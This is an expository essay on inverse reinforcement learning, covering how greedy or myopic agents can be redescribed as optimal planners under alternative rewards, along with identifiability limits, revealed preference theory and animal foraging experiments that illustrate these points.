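# Reading a short-sighted agent as an optimal one: the preferences behaviour reveals and the rule that produces it

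## What separates the rule an agent runs from the preferences its behaviour reveals?

In economics, psychology and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a shopper, a pigeon, a robot or a language model. What it does depends on what it values and on how it turns those values into choices, but an observer sees only the behaviour. The usual way to infer an agent's values is to assume that it chooses the actions that serve them best. Many agents don't. Some take the best option immediately available and ignore what follows, and some accept the first offer that meets a fixed standard. Such an agent usually behaves just as a perfect planner with different values would, so an observer who assumes it plans perfectly will get its values wrong.

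Machine-learning researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer what an agent values from its observed behaviour, given an assumption about how it plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known measure of success and learns behaviour that does well on it.

### The terms

The *environment* consists of the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it in each, and the odds of where each action leads. The standard textbook account, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as environment, including a robot's own motors and even the computation of its rewards. That convention suits an engineer who is setting a task. Someone trying to infer a person's values must instead work out rewards that are inside the agent and out of view.

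A *policy* is the full mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Behaviour alone can reveal nothing beyond the policy, so someone who knows all of it gains nothing by watching the agent longer. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how much the agent values it. The *discount factor* is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value. The *action value* is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted rewards expected after it.

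In symbols, write s for a situation, a for an action and T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′. The policy is π(a | s), the reward function R(s, a), the discount factor γ. If the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on, the action value satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next situations s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. This is one form of the Bellman optimality equation. A perfect planner picks the action with the highest Q. A *greedy agent* picks the action with the highest R and drops the rest of the equation. (Computer scientists also say "greedy" of a rule that picks the highest Q. That rule is optimal, because Q already has the future in it.)

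A *planner* is the decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including any limits and errors it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a function p, so that an agent with reward function R has the policy π = p(R). Any pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it. R only assigns numbers to situations and actions, so everything else about the agent, including its discount factor, has to go into p.

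Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call a person irrational if the person's planner returns a suboptimal policy for at least one possible reward function. Under this definition, rationality is a property of the planner, and a policy can be called rational or irrational only relative to a given reward function.

### Two doors

An agent at a door can take an item worth 2 and stop, or it can wait, for an immediate reward of 0, and collect an item worth 3 at a second door. Taking the first item has an action value of 2 whatever the discount factor γ, while waiting has an action value of 0 + γ × 3. At γ = 0.9 that comes to 2.7, so a perfect planner waits. A greedy agent compares only the immediate rewards, 2 and 0, and takes the first item.

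Sutton and Barto pose a similar problem, an endless loop in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives a reward of 2 one step later. The immediate reward is better at γ = 0, the delayed one is better at γ = 0.9, and they tie at γ = 0.5. In the problem with the two doors, the tie is at γ = 2/3.

Now suppose an observer knows only that the agent takes the 2. At least three decompositions fit.

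| Reading | Planner | Value of early item | Value of later item | Comparison at the first door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 2 | 3 | 2 against 0 |
| Impatient | Perfect, γ = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 against 1.5 |
| Different tastes | Perfect, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 2 against 0.9 |

Many other numbers in the lower two rows would produce the same choice. The impatient planner takes the 2 with any discount factor below 2/3, and a planner with γ = 0.9 takes it as long as it values the later item below about 2.22.

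If the agent is greedy, then 2 and 3 are its *underlying reward*, the numbers its own procedure uses. The 2 and 1 in the bottom row are an *effective reward*, a reward function for which the observed policy would be optimal if the agent planned perfectly. An effective reward was easy to find for two doors, but determining whether one always exists takes more argument.

The low discount factor in the impatient row can be read as a value or as a fault. Chan and colleagues let the environment fix the correct discount factor and count a lower one as a departure from rationality, while economists who measure "time preferences" count it among the things a person wants. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, take a view closer to Chan and colleagues'. Their model of language models playing cooperation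 games has one set of parameters for what the language model values and another for how values become choices, and discounting belongs to the second. The formalism permits either reading, but a helper will want to correct impatience if they regard it as a fault and not if they regard it as a taste.

### Three things called myopia

Writers use "myopic" for greedy agents, for agents that plan only a few steps ahead, and for agents that weight later rewards lightly. These agents differ in the weights they put on rewards now, one step on, two steps on and so forth. A greedy agent has weights of 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. An agent with a planning horizon of three steps and no discounting has weights of 1, 1, 1, and then 0 for every later step. An agent that discounts at 0.5 has weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which never reach zero.

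Chan and colleagues alter the Bellman equation in two separate ways. One lowers the discount factor, γ. The other runs the equation for only h steps, so the agent cares equally about all rewards within that horizon and ignores any beyond it. Setting γ = 0 or h = 1 gives the same greedy agent. Otherwise the two differ, and no discount factor can reproduce the fixed horizon, because any value above zero leaves some weight on every future step, while zero removes even the next one. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, make the same point about their own planners, which cut off the explicit sum of rewards after a set number of steps, where a discounting planner would only shrink the later terms.

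A discounting agent will wait for a distant reward if it is big enough, but an agent with a short planning horizon won't wait for it at any size. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) illustrates this with a navigation task in which an agent with a short planning horizon goes straight to the nearby rewards and never discovers that it could have reached the highest one.

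An example with two doors is too small to tell kinds of short-sightedness apart. A horizon of two steps covers the whole problem, so the only shorter horizon is one step, which is greedy choice. The example is still useful for showing that decompositions are ambiguous.

A real agent may also plan further ahead on some decisions and look only one step ahead on others. Abels and colleagues argue that a fixed discount factor cannot describe such an agent, so they fit both a discount factor and the probability that the language model looks just one step ahead on a given decision. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people also plan unevenly. Time pressure makes their planning shallower, and seeing a large loss can stop them from exploring what might follow it.

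### Preferences without a mechanism

Economists were describing preferences without the mechanism behind them long before anyone wrote a program to infer rewards. Paul Samuelson introduced *revealed preference* in 1938. A shopper who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals that she prefers x to y. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, she must not reveal the reverse on another occasion, so her choices can contradict the theory. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) trace the later work in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Houthakker extended the ban to longer cycles in 1950, and in 1967 Afriat worked out the test for a finite list of purchases. A utility function that rises with the amounts consumed can fit the list if and only if no chain of revealed preferences runs from a purchase x to another purchase made when x would have cost strictly less. In 1938 Samuelson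 hoped to rid consumer theory of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase that the economist Alan Isaac quotes in his lecture notes. The phrase has given Samuelson a reputation as a behaviourist, which Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, calls misleading because from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson was defending a theory of utility as just a ranking. In 1948 Samuelson wrote that a consumer's purchases reveal a pattern of preference "if there is such a consistent pattern".

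Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of treating agents as optimisers even when they plainly aren't calculating anything. He argued that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, just as leaves on a tree grow as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, and an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the equations of motion. Businessmen report setting prices by rules of thumb, but Friedman didn't consider this an objection, because he judged a hypothesis by its predictions. He expected these predictions to be right because firms whose habits happen to agree with maximisation prosper and grow, while other firms lose resources, so the survivors look like maximisers however they decide. He also set a less often quoted condition, that a hypothesis must come with an account of where it works. The formula for falling bodies, for example, works for a compact ball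 but fails for a feather, and success for one purpose doesn't guarantee success for another.

In the doors example, any row of the table satisfies both approaches. A single choice cannot contradict itself, so the agent that takes the 2 passes Samuelson's test, and all three rows predict equally well that it will take the 2 tomorrow. There is a serious case for stopping there. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the preferences in decision theory should be read only as re-descriptions of choice. People choose by habit, by impulse and by long deliberation, and decision theory has also proved useful for rats and pigeons. A theory that treats the psychology as a black box covers all of these cases. But Thoma also allows an analyst to infer broader attitudes, such as a liking for coffee, from the pattern of choices. The rows of the table differ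 in the broader attitudes they imply.

### Why a value learner has to look inside

Suppose a household robot has watched the agent take the 2 a hundred times and must now choose for it when both items are behind the same door. A greedy or impatient agent would want the item worth 3, while an agent with different tastes would want the other one (assuming that the low value belongs to the item and not to the second door). The robot can't tell which kind of agent it is serving from a hundred observations at the first door.

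On another day the items are back in their usual places, but the robot can wait for the agent and deliver the later item one step from now. The impatient agent would still rather have the 2 at once. Whether the greedy agent would do better to wait depends on how much it would mind a step's delay if it took the delay into account. It would do better to wait if it gave a reward one step away a weight of 0.9, but not a weight of 0.5. Its behaviour doesn't reveal which weight is right, because a greedy procedure never uses a discount factor.

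The robot could avoid these questions by copying the policy. It would then take the 2 at the first door, as the agent does, but would have no basis for choosing at a door with both items behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for learning a reward function instead: the learner may need to outperform the person it learns from, work in new environments, or be open to inspection.

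Economists have the same need when a government considers a policy it has never tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom varied the rate, so past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict behaviour under other taxes. They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest application is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Kim and colleagues report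 that, in the same work, a planner that looked ten steps ahead predicted the routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon.

All of this depends on getting the planner roughly right, and observation alone cannot guarantee that, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy under some planner. The usual mistake is to assume that the agent plans perfectly and treat its errors as preferences. Abels and colleagues warn that a language model that looks selfish in a game about shared resources may only be failing to think ahead. Chan and colleagues measured how much this mistake can distort estimates, using simulated people because a real person's reward function isn't available for comparison. When their inference program treated systematically biased people as rational apart from random slips, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their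 behaviour.

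## Can greedy behaviour always be described as optimal for some other reward?

Any single policy in a fixed environment, greedy or not, is optimal for some effective reward at every discount factor below 1. An observer can construct such a reward from the policy alone, but that reward is useless for prediction. Someone who also knows a greedy agent's underlying reward can construct a more informative one, which shows what a perfect planner would have to want in order to behave greedily.

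### Rewarding the agent for whatever it does

In an environment that never ends, any policy that picks a single action in each situation is optimal for a reward that gives 1 to that action and 0 to every other action. An agent following the policy collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can collect more. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) lists this kind of indicator reward among the pathological answers to the inverse problem. It also lists an even less informative reward, which is the same for every action and so makes every policy optimal.

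The indicator reward has to be changed if the agent can end the episode. Suppose the policy stops at once, but a different first action leads into a corridor where following the policy earns 1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, two steps in the corridor are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is more than the 1 for stopping, so a perfect planner would depart from the policy. A reward of 0 for the policy's action and −1 for every other action fixes this, because the policy then scores 0 in total and any departure scores less.

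Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, conclude that finding a reward to make one such policy optimal is "rather trivial". The observer also learns nothing from the indicator reward, because it only restates the policy. To write it down, the observer must already know what the agent does in every situation, and it has no entry for situations in which nobody has watched the agent. It also doesn't rank the actions the agent rejects, so the observer can't use it to predict what the agent will do when its usual choice is unavailable.

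The same construction appears in a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will tend to pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a creature that only twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that is 1 if it does what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had argued from this observation that if all we know about a system is that it maximises expected utility, we know nothing about how it will behave. Grace replies that a theory can be compatible with every behaviour and still make some behaviours more likely than others. She adds that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. In one example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then accepts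 $1 off for coming only in the evenings. It now pays a dollar more than at the start but can't attend the extra classes. Some utility function fits this sequence, such as one that values agreeing to offers. But suppose the assistant's actual motives are to save its owner money and to get a better membership, and it weighs them differently from one offer to the next. Then it has a reason to change its behaviour, and an observer who knew only the indicator reward would not predict the change.

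### Taking the future out of the reward

A better construction starts from the greedy agent's underlying reward R. From the reward of each action, subtract the discounted value of the best immediate reward that the agent can expect to find in the next situation:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max R(s′, a′).

After the end of the episode the maximum counts as 0.

A perfect planner with the reward R′ acts on action values Q′ that satisfy the Bellman equation,

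Q′(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q′(s′, a′).

Substituting Q′ = R into the right-hand side gives R(s, a), minus the discounted best R in the next situation, plus the same quantity. The two future terms cancel and leave R(s, a), which matches the left-hand side, so R is a solution. It is also the only bounded solution. Putting any two bounded functions through the right-hand side reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. Two solutions would come out unchanged, so the gap between them would stay the same, and because γ is below 1, that is possible only if the gap is zero.

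The optimal action values for R′ are therefore exactly R. The planner picks the action with the highest Q′ and the greedy agent picks the action with the highest R, so they choose the same action. The planner does look ahead, but R′ already subtracts from each step's reward the best reward available after it, so looking ahead never changes the planner's choice.

In the two-door example at γ = 0.9, the items keep their values of 2 and 3, because the episode ends when the agent takes one. Waiting has an underlying reward of 0 and leads to the item worth 3, so its effective reward is 0 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.7. At the first door, the planner compares 2 with −2.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 0 and takes the item worth 2. An observer who assumes perfect planning could conclude that the agent values the later item at its full 3 but dislikes the step that leads to it. This dislike has to grow with the value of the later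 item, so if that item were worth 30, waiting would need an effective reward of −27.

This adds a fourth row to the earlier table of readings, and R′ carries more information than the indicator reward. If we remove the 2 and put a third item worth 1 at the first door, the greedy agent takes the 1, since waiting brings it nothing immediately. The planner with R′ does too, because it compares 1 with 0. The repaired indicator reward gives −1 to both actions, so it cannot separate them.

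The cancellation also works if R is replaced by any function that gives the agent's action the highest value in every situation. Subtracting the discounted highest value in the next situation from this function gives a reward for which the policy is optimal. Every effective reward at that discount factor can be constructed this way. R is special only because the greedy agent actually uses it to choose actions.

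Several methods for inferring rewards rely on the same subtraction. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) assumes that an agent chooses noisily according to its optimal action values, and solves the Bellman optimality equation for the immediate reward, working backwards from the final situations. *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, for a fixed policy, rewards and action values correspond one to one in a noisy version of the equation, so a program can learn either and convert it to the other. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) first estimates action values, then recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next situation. All three methods assume that the agent plans ahead. Given a greedy agent's behaviour, they would treat its immediate rewards as action values, subtract the discounted value of a next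 situation that the agent never considered, and return R′ or a related reward.

### Agents that choose at random

Real agents don't make the same choice every time, and a perfect planner varies its choice only when actions tie in value. Researchers therefore usually assume softmax choice. A greedy softmax agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(R(s, a)/λ), where the temperature λ sets how random its choices are. At the first door, with λ = 1, it takes the 2 with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. A softmax planner with the same underlying reward and γ = 0.9 would take the 2 with probability only about 0.33, because its action value for waiting is 2.7.

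A softmax planner's Bellman equation replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, the log-sum-exp λ · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summed over the actions available in s. This is at least as large as the largest Q and exceeds it by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives it from two accounts of why people choose inconsistently. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice (repeated choice among a few options) suppose that each option's appeal gets a random shock every period, which the agent sees and the observer doesn't. Machine-learning researchers suppose that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang proves that the two models produce the same policy when their scales match, so an observer couldn't distinguish them from the agent's choices.

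The construction carries over with the log-sum-exp in place of the maximum:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · λ · log Σ exp(R(s′, a′)/λ).

Substituting Q′ = R into the softmax Bellman equation makes the future terms cancel as before. The softmax planner with reward R′ therefore has action values R and chooses each action with the same probability as the greedy softmax agent. In the two-door example, the reward for waiting under R′ is still −2.7, because the second door offers only one action and the log-sum-exp of a single number is that number. If the agent could also walk away from the second door for a reward of 0, the log-sum-exp there would be about 3.05, and the reward for waiting would be about −2.74.

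Cao and colleagues prove something more general, which needs no underlying reward at all. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each situation. Then the reward

λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

makes the policy optimal for a softmax planner, and v(s) is the total value that this planner expects from situation s. No other reward gives that policy together with that v. Every action needs some probability because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Within that condition, any behaviour whatever can pass for softmax planning.

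If v(s) is the log-sum-exp of a greedy agent's R, this formula gives R′. If v is 0 everywhere, it gives λ · log π(a | s), a softmax version of the indicator reward that scores each action by how likely the agent is to take it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simple version of their inference program recovered this second reward. It was a valid answer for the environment where they had collected the data, but when they changed the environment, a learner trained on that reward in some cases mimicked the expert's old behaviour and failed at the task.

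Economists reached a similar result. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain that for any discount factor from 0 up to 1, some set of utilities fits the observed choices. Without further restrictions, choice data cannot falsify the model. Samuelson's shopper could fail his test because his theory lets her value only the bundles she buys, whereas an unrestricted reward function lets an agent value each action in each situation separately, so no choices can contradict it.

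The free function v amounts to one free number per situation. At the two doors, the greedy softmax agent's choices reveal that waiting is worth 2 less to it in total than the first item. If the first item is worth 2, the immediate reward for waiting plus 0.9 times the value of the later item must equal 0. The observer can satisfy this with a later item worth 3 and a waiting reward of −2.7, or 1 and −0.9, or 0 and 0. Economists commonly choose among such rewards by fixing the reward of one reference action in each situation, often at 0. If they set the reward to 0 for waiting at the first door and for the only available action at the second, they would conclude that the agent sees no value in the later item. Kang calls this a normalisation that does not restrict which choices the model can fit. That is correct, but Abbring and Daljord warn that it can change what the model predicts about situations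 not yet observed.

Some inference methods tacitly make the opposite assumption. In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common approach, the probability of a sequence of actions rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that one widespread form of this model treats the demonstrator as myopic. This form would recover a greedy softmax agent's reward correctly, but if a planner chose an action for the sake of later rewards, the inferred reward would wrongly present that action as immediately rewarding.

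### Two changes to the doors

All the optimal readings agree with the greedy agent as long as nothing changes. Suppose the later item now comes with an extra that any of these agents would value at 3. The greedy agent still compares 2 with 0 and takes the 2. A planner that keeps the old R′ now values waiting at −2.7 + 0.9 × 6 = 2.7, so it waits, as do the other two planners.

A separate test puts both of the household robot's original items at the first door, so the dislike of the step has no effect.

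| Reading | Later item raised by 3 | Both original items at the first door |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the early item (2 against 0) | Takes the later item (3 against 2) |
| Dislikes the step (R′, γ = 0.9) | Waits (2.7 against 2) | Takes the later item (3 against 2) |
| Impatient (γ = 0.5) | Waits (3.0 against 2) | Takes the later item (3 against 2) |
| Different tastes (γ = 0.9) | Waits (3.6 against 2) | Takes the early item (2 against 1) |

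Raising the value of the later item distinguishes the greedy agent from all three planners, which offering the items together cannot do. The greedy agent never waits, however valuable the later item becomes, while each planner eventually does. Raising the value gradually could also distinguish the planners from one another, because they start to wait at different points. The impatient planner starts once the extra is worth more than 1, the planner with different tastes at about 1.22, and the planner that dislikes the step at about 2.22.

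An observer could make R′ fit the agent's behaviour again by recalculating it. If the later item is worth 6, the new R′ assigns −5.4 to waiting, and the planner takes the 2 again. But the observer must then claim that the agent's dislike of the same step doubled because the later item became more valuable. Recalculating R′ also requires knowing the underlying reward and the greedy rule, which are enough to predict the agent's choice without R′.

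R′ depends on the transition probabilities T and the rewards available in the next situation, so it describes both the agent and its surroundings. If the surroundings change and R′ is not recalculated, the planner may no longer match the greedy agent. Suppose that both items are gone and the agent can either leave by the first door for a reward of −1 or walk on to an empty second door for a reward of 0. The greedy agent walks on, since 0 is better than −1. The planner with the old R′ leaves, because R′ still assigns −2.7 to walking on, a value that came from an item that is now gone.

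Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to the old rules will give misleading forecasts.

### Where no reward will do

Fu and colleagues argue for allowing only rewards that depend on the situation and not on the action. They prove that if the true reward has this form, and the environment meets a condition on how its situations connect, then a reward of the same form that explains the agent in one environment will lead to the right behaviour in every environment. Cao and colleagues later stated the condition more exactly, because on some readings the original was not sufficient.

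However, rewards on situations alone cannot explain every policy. Suppose an agent can stay in its room or move to a second one at each step, and it always moves. If rewards depend only on the room the agent is in, staying and moving bring the same immediate reward, so the agent can strictly prefer to move only if its future is better in the other room. Each room would then have to be better than the other, which is impossible. A reward of 0 everywhere would make constant movement optimal, but it would make every other policy optimal too. A reward for the act of moving would explain the behaviour.

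Cao and colleagues show that an action-independent reward can explain a softmax planner's policy if and only if a single set of values for the situations accounts for all the differences in the log-probabilities of actions. This condition gives roughly one equation for every pair of situation and action, but only one unknown per situation, so most policies fail it.

The inverse problem began with a restricted class of this sort. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear controller minimises some quadratic cost, built from the squares of errors and corrections, and whether an observer could recover that cost from the controller's rule. A linear controller makes a correction proportional to the error it measures, as a simple cruise control does when a car drifts from its set speed. Cao and colleagues work through a modern version with softmax choice and quadratic rewards.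 They find that a reward on the error alone can explain a linear controller for only one strength of correction. When the size of the random disturbances doesn't depend on the error or the correction, that strength is the one that aims to remove the whole error in a single step, because nothing in the reward discourages large corrections. A cruise control that removes half the error at each step looks optimal only if the observer assumes that its reward also penalises corrections.

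Rewards that depend on both the situation and the action also have limits when the observer wants to do more than make one policy optimal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some sets of policies, no reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every policy outside it worse. For example, a driver may keep left on both of two roads, or right on both, but must not mix the two. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then keeping left and keeping right are both optimal on each road. A driver who keeps left on one road and right on the other is then always choosing an optimal action, so this dangerous policy is optimal too. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

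Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that the reward rank all policies in the right order, including the bad ones. They argue that this matters in practice because learning programs seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to compare the imperfect ones correctly. They show that when someone cares about two separate rewards, a single reward can reproduce that person's ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the two. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can rank policies by whichever of the two rewards comes out worse, or by how many of the rewards reach a target level. A single reward also usually can't express an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

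R′ still describes the greedy agent, since that requires only the greedy policy to be optimal, but it is a poor guide for grading other policies. At the first door, R′ assigns −2.7 to waiting and then credits the later item, for a total of 0, so a learner that waits ranks below one that takes the 2. Under the agent's own values and γ = 0.9, waiting ranks higher, at 2.7 to 2.

The positive answer at the start of this section also depends on what counts as a situation. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that wants to keep the smaller of two running totals as high as possible. Its best next action depends on what it has already collected, so it may act differently in two moments that look identical to an observer who ignores the totals. The observer can explain the difference by including the totals in the situation. Grace's twitching creature is the extreme case, where each situation includes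 the whole history of the world. Any behaviour then fits some reward, but no situation occurs twice, so a record of past choices doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

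## Can a short-sighted rule behave as though it planned ahead?

A greedy agent behaves like a perfect planner if its immediate rewards already account for future rewards. Any reward function R and discount factor γ determine a set of optimal action values Q. A greedy agent whose immediate reward is Q picks the action with the highest Q in each state. A perfect planner with reward R and discount factor γ does the same, so the two have the same policy, provided they break ties the same way.

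At the first door, with γ = 0.9, Q is 2 for taking the item and 2.7 for waiting. A greedy agent whose rewards are these Q-values waits, although it never considers what is behind the second door. Subtracting the discounted best next reward, as before, gives waiting an effective reward of 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 and leaves the items at 2 and 3, so the agent looks like a patient planner that values only the items. An agent can therefore follow a myopic procedure without having myopic effective preferences.

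A planner also ends up comparing 2 with 2.7, but the two agents can act differently when the world changes. If the later item drops in value to 1, the planner recalculates, gets 0.9 for waiting and takes the 2. The greedy agent still has 2.7 stored for waiting, so it keeps waiting until someone or something else corrects the number. If it corrected the number itself by looking ahead, it would be planning. Its apparent foresight has to come from outside its decision procedure and can go out of date.

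### Blue jays and the next meal

Animals look extremely impatient in the standard laboratory test, a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) cites experiments in which the larger reward contained three times as much food, but rats chose it 20 per cent of the time and pigeons 3 per cent. Yet when they forage, many animals come fairly close to maximising their long-term rate of food intake. *The adaptive value of preference for immediacy* (Stephens and Anderson, 2001) proposed that one short-sighted rule could produce both results.

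In one experiment, blue jays faced the same amounts of food and the same delays in two formats. In the "self-control" format, a jay waited out an interval between trials and then chose between a small amount after a short delay and twice as much after a longer one. In the "patch" format, it always received the small amount first. It could then leave and start a new trial, or stay for the rest, which brought the total to the large amount at the longer delay. The interval was 30 or 90 seconds, the short delay 5 or 50 seconds, and the long delay 60 or 90 seconds. The two formats offered the same long-term rates of food, but the jays came closer to maximising that rate in the patch format.

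The proposed rule is to pick whichever option gives the most food per second up to the next food, and to ignore everything after that. Suppose the amounts are 1 and 2, the interval is 90 seconds and the delays are 5 and 60 seconds. Always choosing the small amount yields 1 unit every 95 seconds, and always choosing the large one yields 2 every 150 seconds, which is a higher rate.

| Format | Small amount, or leaving | Large amount, or staying | The rule's choice |
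|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | 1 in 5 s (0.200 per second) | 2 in 60 s (0.033 per second) | Small |
| Patch | 1 in 95 s (0.011 per second) | 1 more in 55 s (0.018 per second) | Stay for the large |

In the patch format, the rule always agrees with long-term maximisation. A bird that always stays gets 2 units in 95 + 55 seconds, so its long-term rate is a weighted average of the two rates in the bottom row. This average is higher than the rate for leaving exactly when the rate for staying is higher than the rate for leaving, and the rule compares those same two rates. In the self-control format, the interval comes after the food and the rule leaves it out. According to Carter and colleagues' figures, the rule then makes the wrong choice in two of the eight combinations of delays, both of which have the long interval and the 5-second delay.

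If this account is right, the jay only needed to evolve a rule that works when food comes in patches, without any estimate of the distant future. But Carter and colleagues report that later tests found jays don't purely follow the short-term rule, although similar experiments again found better choices in the patch format. They also ran both formats with students, 216 in one experiment and 163 in another, who chose between 25 and 50 cents. Their choices were also closer to optimal in the patch format. A programming error shortened some of the intervals in the first experiment, so the second is better evidence.

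Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, found a larger gap in four rhesus monkeys. In the standard test, a delay of only 1.3 to 2.6 seconds halved a reward's value to them. In the foraging task, the same monkeys could stay at a patch whose rewards shrank each time they stayed, or leave and go 4.8 to 12.8 seconds without a reward. Their discount rates predicted that they would stay far too long, but all four left much earlier than that. A formula for optimal foraging with no fitted parameters predicted their behaviour better. A monkey's impatience in one task on a given day also did not predict its impatience in the other.

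Blanchard and Hayden's explanation differs from the jay rule. They suspect that the monkeys do not understand the timing of the standard test, in which a blank period after each reward makes every trial equally long. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* cites supporting evidence that animals discount less when a cue or a small extra reward marks that period. As its title indicates, however, rats did not show the monkeys' sharp contrast between the tasks.

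Even an agent that perfectly maximises its long-term food intake would sometimes take the small amount. If the interval in the example above is 30 seconds, the small amount yields 1 unit every 35 seconds and the large amount yields 2 units every 90 seconds, so the bird should switch to the small amount. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* concludes that how long such an agent will wait is a consequence of its environment and not a trait of the agent. An observer who infers a discount factor from the bird's choices would conclude that its preferences had changed when only the interval had changed.

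### Rewards made for a shallow planner

A designer can make a short-sighted agent act as though it planned ahead by changing the reward it pursues. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) distinguish the reward a designer uses to judge an agent from the internal reward the agent pursues. If the agent planned perfectly, no internal reward would serve the designer better than the designer's own. But Sorg and colleagues found that a different internal reward could serve the designer better when agents had common limitations, such as a cap on how many steps ahead they plan. In the two-door example with values 2 and 3, a designer can get a greedy robot to wait by giving it an internal reward of 2.7 for waiting.

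Later researchers had programs find the internal reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) looks for the internal reward that maximizes the designer's reward over the agent's lifetime of learning, because exploration that lowers reward in one episode may raise it in a later one. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) adjusts the internal reward while the agent is learning. It also points out that the designer of a limited agent may want an internal reward whose optimal policy differs from the optimal policy for the designer's reward, because the agent won't reach the latter anyway.

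The far-sighted part can be a rough guess. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the reward and the discount factor with

r(s, a) + (1 − λ) · γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) and λγ,

where h is a guess at how much each situation is worth in the long run. Setting λ = 1 leaves the problem as it was. With λ = 0 the agent is greedy, and if h is also exactly right, its reward is Q, which is the identity at the start of this section.

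They illustrate the values in between with a row of ten cells. The agent starts in the third cell, with a reward of 0.1 close by on the left and a penalty of 0.2 in the way on the right. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to go right. Halving the discount factor without any guess makes the agent behave myopically. Using the value of wandering at random as the guess restores the best policy. The myopic policy earns more from the starting cell than wandering does, but using its value as the guess doesn't restore the best policy. The guess from random wandering works because it rises and falls in the same places as the true values. Similarly, in the example with two doors, any internal reward above 2 for waiting would work as well as 2.7.

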